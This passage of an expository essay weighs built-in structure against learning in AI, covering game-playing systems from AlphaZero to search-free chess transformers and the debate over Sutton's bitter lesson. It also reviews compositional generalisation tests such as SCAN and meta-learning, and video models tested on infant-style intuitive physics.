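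AlphaZero kept tree search, convolution and perfect knowledge of the rules. Its input also had a separate layer for each type of piece and counters for rules such as the draw by repetition. At least one design choice mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped format for chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost identical.

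MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, no longer used the rules inside its search. AlphaZero needed them there to work out what the board would look like after each imagined move. MuZero learned three functions instead:

1. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and computes the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
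3. The third computes move probabilities and a value from a hidden state.

Training adjusts all three together so that their predictions match the search's shares, the rewards and the results. A hidden state only has to contain the information needed for those predictions and need not depict the board.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as a perfect simulator even when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari games. It still had tree search, a convolutional network and a prepared description of the board. The game software also supplied the legal moves in the current position and the winner, so MuZero did not learn the rules from nothing.

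These results count against Marcus's prediction, which he called indisputable, that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more human knowledge, because MuZero did as well without a simulator. Marcus also expected that one system for both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than either earlier system. He was half right, because MuZero needed more built-in algorithms, to learn a model and search with it, but less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero.

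### Strong chess without search at play time

Tree search was the largest built-in component left. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to choose chess moves without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days. The transformer learned to predict these estimates from a short text description of the position. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

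The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization cannot explain this, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training.

But search supplied every training label, and Ruoss and colleagues also used some search during play. The transformer sees one position at a time and sometimes played aimlessly when it had several winning moves, so they used Stockfish to confirm such positions and choose among the top moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, describes Ruoss and colleagues' work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*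 (2025) reports a newer transformer that also learned from Stockfish. Leela's own transformer plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), but it learned through self-play with tree search.

Search also helps a trained network. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero was rated 1,777 when it used only its move probabilities and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. An older Leela network rose from 2,292 to 2,858 with search. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Training can thus move much of what search discovers into a network's weights, but nobody in this line of work has produced that knowledge without search.

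| System | What its designers removed | What they still built in | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, expert-designed features | Rules, tree search, convolution, board grid, symmetries | 4.9 million games against itself, or 29 million in the longer run |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries | Rules, tree search, convolution, board grid | 21 million games of Go, 44 million of chess and 24 million of shogi against itself |
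| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Tree search, convolution, board grid, legal moves in the current position | Games against itself, or Atari play |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | Most search at play time, convolution | Attention, a text format for positions, legal moves, a check for repetition | 15.3 billion Stockfish estimates for positions from human games |

In every case the test contained new positions and new opponents, but the game was the one the system had trained on.

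### Is search human knowledge or a general method?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning from reward), would not count AlphaGo Zero's use of search against it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that building in human knowledge of a subject helps at first, but progress then stalls and general methods that exploit growing computing power overtake it. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game, and Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Sutton concluded that designers should not build in ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, a list close to what Marcus wants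 built in.

Tree search contains no facts about Go. The same basic procedure works for chess, shogi and Atari, and related planning methods have helped with logistics and chemical synthesis, so search is general by Buckner's test. But people still had to discover it and engineers had to build it in, and researchers first devised the Monte Carlo version for Go. Search also suits some problems better than others. MuZero's designers had to adapt it for single-player games with rewards during play, and they did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

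Search is both a general method, as Sutton says, and innate machinery, as Marcus says. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against a blank slate and for hybrid systems as an engineering choice. It doesn't support building in concepts such as object or cause, because search isn't a concept of that kind.

The later systems fit Sutton's essay fairly well, since DeepMind removed the symmetries and then the simulator without losing strength. Convolution is a harder case. Marcus said he would be astonished if a Go program did as well with similar training time but without convolution or something equivalent. The chess transformers do without it, but they play a different game and were trained differently, so his prediction is still unresolved. Sutton accepted convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" in computer vision, which is hard to reconcile with his advice against building in space and symmetries.

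Some designers have also put built-in structure back into their systems. Ruoss and colleagues report that Leela's transformers outperform their own at similar sizes, with less computation, because of adaptations specific to chess. Sutton can answer that such gains are temporary, but he could say the same of any success of built-in knowledge, which makes the bitter lesson difficult to test. The board games support what Rogers (2026), in slides for a machine learning conference, calls the "soft" reading of the lesson, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. They don't support the "hard" reading, that scale is all you need.

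Language models make "human knowledge" harder to define. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models exploit massive computation but are also a way to put in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel objected that such models had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics resembles standard planning, whereas in the physical world a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions. Marcus counts text as experience, not built-in knowledge, so he means something different by human knowledge when he recommends giving it to machines than Sutton does when he warns against it.

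Sutton repeated his view in a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he called language models both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample to it, and said he wanted an agent whose design contains "nothing specific to the world". Under his proposed design, OaK, an agent would set its own subproblems and learn from them throughout its life. He acknowledged that he could not yet show OaK working at large scale, because neural networks still tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones.

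He also conceded two points to Patel that bring him closer to Marcus. He described the bitter lesson as an observation about one period of history that need not hold for the next seventy years. He also said that when deep learning systems generalise well, it is because researchers tried different representations until one worked: "The researchers did it." Marcus similarly complains that AI systems contain a lot of innate machinery that nobody acknowledges.

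### Removing structure or starting from minds

DeepMind's series of programs is Marcus's main example of the reductive method. The method's great advantage is that each removal of built-in structure can serve as an experiment. With MuZero, DeepMind showed that a designer can take the simulator out of the search, which no argument about the nature of Go could have established. But DeepMind often changed several things at once, and it published no version of AlphaGo Zero that learned without any search.

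Marcus warns that the minimal machinery for one class of tasks may not be enough for another. Go, chess and shogi are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part and the moves are discrete. Poker has hidden cards, and the program DeepStack needed different built-in structure to play it well. The strategy game Diplomacy depends on forming coalitions, and charades depends on acting and language. Both require players to work out what others are thinking.

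MuZero's success on Atari shows that the approach works on a wider range of problems than Marcus had evidence for in 2018, and DeepMind later adapted it to formal mathematics in AlphaProof. But mainly the training procedure carries over to new problems. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. When Patel raised the same limitation in MuZero, Sutton answered that DeepMind had never aimed for one agent that played every game. He added that current methods are not good at transferring what they learn even from one situation to another.

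Board games also make experience unusually easy to gather. AlphaZero could lose millions of chess games and use only electricity and computer time, whereas a robot that learns by trial and error can be damaged when it falls.

In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis propose starting instead from what is known about minds. Researchers would first work out how to implement basic knowledge of time, space, causality, physical objects and people, and then build a system that can extend it. Marcus and Davis object that AlphaGo has no idea what a stone or a board is, and would need retraining from scratch for a rectangular board. The bitter lesson does not directly refute their proposal, because the chess researchers who lost to brute-force search had built in the knowledge of expert players, whereas Marcus and Davis want to build in what a young child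 may start with.

The board games cannot settle whether a learner needs such concepts, because their designers had already divided the world into pieces and squares. AlphaZero never had to learn that a knight remains the same piece when it moves. MuZero's Atari results are more relevant, because it learned to play very well from raw pixels with no built-in concept of an object. They show that a learner can succeed without that built-in concept in games it has practised at length, but not that it could succeed in a game where objects behave in new ways.

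## Following new combinations of familiar words

English speakers know thousands of words and keep meeting them in new combinations. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people understand them. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and they thought nothing about a neural network guaranteed it.

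### Why symbols make systematicity the default

A symbolic system might store the first sentence as LOVES(John, Mary), a relation followed by two names in order. To build this expression, the system must be able to represent each part and put a name in each slot, so it can also build LOVES(Mary, John). A network may instead represent the sentence as a pattern of activity across many units, and that pattern need not contain reusable pieces for John, Mary and loving. Training could therefore produce a network that handles one sentence but fails on the other.

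*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the argument with a language of four sentences, made from two names and one relation. A network could store these as a list of four unrelated items and never make a mistake, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences rather than just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, since it could implement a symbolic system, but they wanted a theory from which systematicity follows.

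Symbolic theories do not strictly guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could include a rule that "John" may appear only in the first slot. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit this, but reply that such a rule would make the grammar more complicated and would need its own justification. The argument is therefore about inductive bias, because a symbolic system favours the general rule unless someone adds an exception. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, conceded that systematicity comes almost automatically in symbolic systems but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in networks. Other critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed.

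### The SCAN test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment called SCAN. A learner must translate simple English commands into sequences of actions. There are 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" works out as follows:

1. "Jump around left" means turning in a full circle and jumping after each quarter turn. This gives LTURN JUMP four times, or 8 actions.
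2. "Twice" repeats those actions, which makes 16.
3. "Walk opposite right" means turning right twice and then walking. This gives RTURN RTURN WALK, or 3 actions.
4. "Thrice" repeats them, which makes 9.
5. "And" joins the two parts in order, for a total of 25 actions. "After" would have put the second part first.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which were the standard design for translation at the time and had no built-in grammar. One network read the command a word at a time and condensed it into a list of numbers, and a second produced the actions from that list. The researchers tried 180 versions, some with attention, and trained each five times from different random starting weights.

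| Test | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 per cent of all commands | The other 20 per cent | 99.8% |
| Length | All commands that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and all commands for other actions | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and all commands for other actions | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

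The networks could generalise well in the random test, where one reached about 93 per cent accuracy after training on only 4 per cent of the commands. But the parts of each test command had usually appeared in similar contexts during training. In the "jump" test, the networks had been trained on "walk twice" and "run twice", and "jump" on its own made up a tenth of their training, yet they could almost never carry out "jump twice".

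The "turn left" result helps to explain why. The action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the networks had often produced it as part of a longer sequence, whereas they had produced JUMP only by itself. As in Marcus's copying example, the networks did not apply what they had learned about the other items to the one they had not practised. The length test is harder to interpret, because the networks often stopped at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

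The fairness of the "jump" test is debatable. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Adding 8 longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3 per cent, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4 per cent. They also helped to design another version, in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which tests new arrangements of words that the network has already learned to combine. The networks did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the team still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. Later in 2018, *Jump to better conclusions* objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

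The networks' mistakes reveal more than their scores. One network that had done well on the "turn left" test could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", although a person who understood the first command would be unlikely to fail on the second.

### Practising on invented languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn general rules if it practised on many related problems. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, uses a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Training goes like this:

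1. A program invents a small grammar, in which four words stand for coloured circles and three words act as functions that repeat or rearrange circles.
2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 solved examples and 10 queries.
3. The transformer receives the solved examples and a query as one long input, without the grammar, and produces a sequence of circles.
4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
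5. The next problem has a different grammar, so a word that meant "red" may now mean "blue" or "repeat three times".

Memorising what a word means is useless under these conditions, so the transformer can improve only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples it is given. After 100,000 such problems, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested it on a grammar they had held back. In one version of this grammar, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Blicket" places the circle before it on both sides of the circle after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "wif blicket dax" therefore gives green-red-green, and "kiki" swaps this with the blue circle to give blue-green-red-green.

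Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 adults, who answered 80.7 per cent of the queries correctly, and 72.5 per cent of those that needed longer answers than any in the examples. The transformer scored 82.4 and 77.8 per cent when it chose answers at random according to its own probabilities. When it always chose its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs made no mistakes. The transformer also made some of the same errors as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in about a fifth of the training answers.

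A comparison with ordinary training is better evidence, because only the training differed and the built-in design stayed the same. The same kind of transformer, trained only on the 14 examples, answered none of the queries correctly in any of ten runs.

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created practice problems by shuffling meanings, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one problem and LOOK in the next. Accuracy on the "jump" test was 99.78 per cent, against 0.73 per cent for a transformer trained in the usual way. On COGS, which requires translating English sentences into logical formulas, the method reached 99.13 per cent on tests of new words and word combinations. But it scored zero on SCAN's length test and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, but that it will not by itself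 enable a standard network to solve problems that differ from them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the transformer failed even on some problems of the kind it had practised. They tested the version trained only on correct answers, using 100 random queries from the same grammar as the human comparison. It answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, but got 25 wrong under every assignment. On one query, accuracy was 62 per cent when the word it had to use in a new way meant green, but 16 per cent when that word meant yellow. The practice rules had all produced between two and eight circles, and the transformer could not learn a rule that repeated something once or nine times. New versions trained without any rules that repeated something four times could not reliably learn such a rule either.

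They did not test people on these queries, so the size of the gap is unknown. But a person who can learn "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" will surely manage "repeat four times". The transformer had learned to infer many rules, but it had not learned to treat the number of repetitions as a variable.

These failures also matter for Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would refute them, but a single systematic network would not. Goodale and Mascarenhas also require an explanation of why the method must produce such networks. Lake and Baroni's method does not yet meet the weaker requirement, but it shows that a standard network can do much more than ordinary training had suggested.

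### Putting a preference into the starting weights

Meta-learning can also prepare a network to learn a new language by changing its weights. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths took the network's starting preferences from a Bayesian learner. Such a learner gives every hypothesis a prior probability before it sees any data, and revises these probabilities as data come in. Here the hypotheses were artificial languages described with a few basic operations, such as "join these" or "one or more copies of this". The prior favoured languages with short descriptions.

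McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from this prior. For each one, they trained a copy of a recurrent network on some of the language's strings, tested the copy on others, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. If θ stands for the starting weights and the copy takes one training step, its new weights are

θ′ = θ − α × (slope of the training error at θ)

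where α is the learning rate. Meta-learning then changes θ to reduce the test error at θ′.

Suppose that a learner has a single weight, that each task is to reach a target number, and that one training step takes the weight halfway there. If the targets are 4 and 6, a learner that starts at 0 gets to 2 or 3, while one that starts at 5 gets to 4.5 or 5.5. Meta-learning would therefore set the starting point at 5. Starting at 5 hardly helps with a target of 50, because the learner gets to 27.5 instead of the 25 it would reach from 0.

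The specially prepared network learned 56 new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner. The same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, and used a measure called perplexity to test how well they predicted the next word. A perplexity of 20 means that a network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

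With all the data, the preparation barely changed perplexity, which was 19.67 with it and 19.75 without it. With half the data, the figures were 22.7 and 23.4. The largest improvement, from 57.4 to 51.2, came when a much smaller network had only a thirty-second of the data, about 270,000 words. The preparation also helped with deeply repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", a result that fits the operations in the prior. For other kinds of grammar, the benefit was small or absent.

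In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues doubt that the network acquired the Bayesian learner's prior at all. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each artificial language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it got worse at predicting new strings, which would not happen with a Bayesian learner. They also tested a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network could tell where a string should end for up to 38 As, but not for any of the longer strings they tried, whereas the Bayesian learner's rule works for any number.

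Goodale and colleagues (2025) explain the gains differently in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They found that meta-training on one well-chosen artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000. This suggests that the network acquires useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a general preference for short descriptions. Either way, it starts the new task with structure that makes learning faster.

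### What child-sized data can teach

Children learn language from far fewer words than current models do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for children, whereas large language models train on trillions. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to build the best model they can within these limits. One track allows up to 10 million words and another up to 100 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

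Models of this size learn a good deal of grammar. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia. They checked whether the models gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. All 48 did better than chance on 64 of 96 tests, while a larger GPT-2 trained on about two hundred times as much text did so on 93. Forty-six of the 48 models also learned three kinds of sentence in the same order as children, though this may only reflect how common each kind is.

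Some of these successes came from shortcuts. In "the boy that the girls know sings", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "girls" is closer. The models did no better than chance on such sentences when the two nouns differed in number. The larger GPT-2 got more than 75 per cent of them right. Training on a different kind of text may also help. Evanson and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models trained on speech to children did about as well as much larger models on grammar tests. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* (2026) reports that models trained on about 10 million tokens of such speech use sentence structure to learn what verbs mean, as children are thought to do.

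This evidence weakens but does not refute the claim that grammar must be innate. Noam Chomsky popularized the argument that children hear too little to learn some rules from experience. For example, English speakers accept "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" but reject "Who will the judge visit the spy and?", although such sentences rarely come up. Networks with no built-in grammar can learn many such rules from text. However, Griffiths and colleagues judge that models trained on about as much language as a child hears are still much less capable than large models. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths, objects that the models in earlier studies had more data and easier tasks than children.

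The models' shortcomings do not show that children have innate grammar either. Children also see, act and talk with people, and they may have general biases that a transformer lacks. According to the comment, McCoy and Griffiths' result, if correct, would suggest that networks need something like Chomsky's Universal Grammar, inborn knowledge of how human languages work. That goes too far, because the operations in McCoy and Griffiths' prior mostly come from a standard notation for patterns in text, and repetition or copying could be just as useful for learning a tune.

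### Has the built-in structure gone or only moved?

Lake and Baroni correctly attribute their transformer's systematic behaviour to data rather than to its design, but they also designed the data. Every practice grammar had functions that applied to any suitable word, so every problem required operations over variables. For SCAN, they decided which words could exchange meanings and kept the meanings of words such as "twice" and "and" fixed. For COGS, they sorted words into classes such as common nouns and names. They think a learner could discover such classes from how words are used, but their model did not have to.

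*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains mathematically why these choices matter. A network that learns to predict well across many tasks comes to approximate a Bayesian learner whose prior is the mix of tasks it practised on, so whoever chooses the tasks also chooses the prior. When the designers write all the practice problems, as in these experiments, most of the structure is in the training rather than the network.

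The move still helps engineers, who can give examples of the behaviour they want without inventing a mechanism for it. It also leaves open where the practice problems come from. If they come from ordinary life, then LeCun is right that experience can provide the structure. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, much as a meta-learner improves with practice, though they concede that no child trains on thousands of invented grammars. Marcus's reply to those who call evolution a learning process also applies here.

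Large language models test how far broad experience can go, since most of their training text was not designed to teach systematicity. In Lake and Baroni's trial, GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on their invented-language task. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) still described large language models as struggling with tests of systematic generalisation, and extended Lake and Baroni's method from words to shapes on a grid.

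Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake and McCoy, are more optimistic. They report that large models can combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even GPT-2 produced sentences with new grammatical structures, and about 67 per cent of the sentences it generated had a structure that did not appear in its training data. A misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, but they judge the gap between networks and people to be smaller than ever. They add that networks have shown these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. It is still an open question whether a learner could acquire them from experience more like a child's.

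## Learning how objects behave from video

Infants watch things move for months before they understand any words. Elizabeth Spelke believes they start with a concept of objects, rather than having to work it out from this experience. In this concept, objects are solid bodies that continue to exist out of sight, move along unbroken paths and cannot pass through one another. Representations of objects also come first on Marcus's list of ten primitives. In reply, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta trained a network on ordinary video, without a built-in concept of objects, and gave it the kind of test that psychologists give babies.

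### Surprise as a measure

In a violation-of-expectation test, psychologists show a baby two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and measure how long the baby looks at each. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards, like a drawbridge, towards a box. The babies looked longer when the screen kept going through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped at the box. In a later experiment, infants of two and a half months looked longer when an object went behind one pillar and came out from behind another without crossing the gap.

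A baby may also look longer at something just because it is eye-catching. Researchers usually show the ordinary parts of a scene many times first, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The failed replications of Marcus's syllable experiment also relied on looking times, though they didn't directly test the findings about objects. Even a reliable finding doesn't show where the knowledge came from. *Origins of Knowledge*, which reviews research on animals that can move about soon after birth, points out that the infant evidence fits very early learning as well as it fits unlearned knowledge.

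Researchers can use the same method on any network that predicts parts of a video. They define surprise as the size of the network's prediction error. The network passes a test if its error is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, so random guessing would pass about 50 per cent of the tests.

### PLATO starts with objects

PLATO, which DeepMind published in 2022, learned from 300,000 two-second videos of simulated blocks and balls that rolled, fell, collided and disappeared behind curtains. With each frame, the simulator also supplied a mask showing which pixels belonged to which object, and it listed the objects in the same order throughout the video. PLATO therefore started with scenes already divided into objects, and with each object's identity over time. It had to learn how objects behave:

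1. One network compresses the appearance of each object into a code of 16 numbers.
2. A second network, with a separate memory for each object, calculates how the objects affect one another and predicts their codes in the next frame.
3. Training reduces the difference between the predicted codes and the actual ones.

In the test, PLATO turns its predicted codes back into an image. Its surprise at each frame is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual pixels, and these sums are added up over the video. Each test has two possible and two impossible videos. DeepMind made the impossible ones by splicing the possible ones together, so that both pairs contain the same frames and no single frame gives the answer away. If P is the total surprise for the possible pair and I the total for the impossible pair, PLATO is correct when I is larger. The relative surprise is

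(I − P) / (I + P)

This averaged 0.044 for continuity, or about 9 per cent more error on the impossible videos. It averaged 0.007, or about 1.4 per cent more error, for objects that changed behind a curtain. The differences are small but appeared in all five training runs.

DeepMind then removed the division into objects. A "flat" version of the system compressed the whole scene into one code of 128 numbers, the same total as in PLATO's eight object codes.

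| Concept | Example of an impossible event | PLATO | Flat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes from one pillar to another without crossing the gap | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | A ball bounces off a block in the wrong direction | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | A block falls through the bottom of a container and the floor | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | A plank falls flat on an object, as if the object had vanished | 68% | 51% |
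| Unchangeableness | Objects have swapped places when a curtain rises | 66% | 49% |

The flat version performed at chance on three concepts, and its results on the other two varied widely between training runs. The psychologist Susan Hespos, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far", and saw the result as confirming research on babies. However, the flat version lacked the separate memories and the calculation of how objects affect one another, as well as the division into objects, so the comparison supports the three together. The division into objects was also not enough by itself, since PLATO could not tell possible from impossible events when DeepMind left the second network untrained.

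PLATO's second network needed only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours, to do well. But the first network had already trained on images from all 300,000, so 28 hours understates how much the system had seen. PLATO also scored between 77 and 97 per cent on three kinds of test using another team's videos of unfamiliar shapes, such as rabbits and bowling pins. In informal trials, DeepMind found that the flat version came much closer to PLATO when the training videos resembled the tests. If that result holds up, it supports Marcus, because it would mean that built-in objects help most when the tests differ from the training videos.

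### V-JEPA starts without them

V-JEPA, Meta's network, learns from video without object masks or a list of objects. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The training procedure cuts a short clip into small patches and hides large regions of it. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called representations, and a predictor uses them to estimate the representations of the hidden patches. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the representations that the predictor learns to match. Because V-JEPA predicts representations and not pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details. Its designers built in attention and the position of each patch in space and time, but nothing that groups patches into objects.

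To measure surprise, Garrido and colleagues give V-JEPA the first few frames of a window and have it predict the representation of the rest:

surprise = Σ |predicted number − actual number|

If the prediction is (2, 0, 5) and the actual representation is (2, 1, 3), the surprise is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. They slide the window through both videos, average the surprise for each, and count the video with the higher average as the one V-JEPA classifies as impossible.

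The main V-JEPA model scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, which uses simple simulated scenes, and 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated. It scored 62 per cent on InfLevel, a set of real videos that Marcus helped to design. To compare concepts, Garrido and colleagues trained five smaller models and tested them against 20 untrained networks of the same design.

| Concept | Test set | Trained | Untrained |
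|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72% | 53% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Support | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

The untrained networks show that the design alone could not produce these results. Predicting representations also seems to matter, because VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks. How the patches were hidden mattered less, since hiding them at random lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points.

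Training made no significant difference for constant colour, collisions or solidity. Solidity is a serious gap because Spelke's claim is that objects are both lasting and solid. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects seldom collide in the training videos. They also note that InfLevel's solidity and gravity tests depend on an earlier clip that V-JEPA could not take in.

V-JEPA scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys concept even when trained on only 128 hours of unique video, all of it from online tutorials. But training repeated each hour about two thousand times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video. Garrido and colleagues also reported each concept's score using whichever number of opening frames gave the best result, though using a fixed number lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

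They conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their experiment supports this well for permanence, continuity and constant shape in simple scenes.

### Harder tests and hidden balls

Several of the same researchers soon published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their shape.

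| | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The machine scores in the first two columns are the best of several runs, so they overstate typical performance. They all date from 2025 and are little guide to the strongest models of late 2026. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports somewhat higher scores, between roughly 55 and 68 per cent, from classifiers trained on the internal representations of video models. This is an easier task for the models, because the classifiers learn from labelled examples of possible and impossible events.

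An experiment by Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, shows how a network might score 50 per cent. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both settings the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on a platform and impossible over an opening, but V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both. A network that responds this way gets one setting right and the other wrong, so it would score at chance on IntPhys 2, which includes both settings for each event. The three researchers work at secondary schools and used only one kind of scene for this test, but a university group, Xie and Alanwar (2026), found something similar with filmed magic tricks. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, they report that V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion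 and not the moments that people found surprising.

Xie and Alanwar also tested directly what V-JEPA 2 retains about a hidden ball. They hid part of a scene and checked whether the predictor's output for that part was closer to the encoder's representation of a scene with the ball or of one without it. In one version of the model, the output was at first closer to the scene with the ball in 92 per cent of cases, but this fell to zero about a quarter of a second later. When a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could still detect the ball in the encoder's representation of the box more than 90 per cent of the time. The predictor barely used this information. After half a second, the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes.

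Further training on natural video helped the predictor keep track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so predicting representations does not rule out object permanence. After a short course of training on simulated videos, in which balls went into boxes that later opened, it predicted the ball inside the box every time. Its score on the first IntPhys test also rose from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. But videos without any boxes raised the score just as much, and even videos in which objects jumped to random places in every frame raised it to 88.7 per cent. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence of object permanence, which weakens Garrido and colleagues' case based on V-JEPA's 98 per cent.

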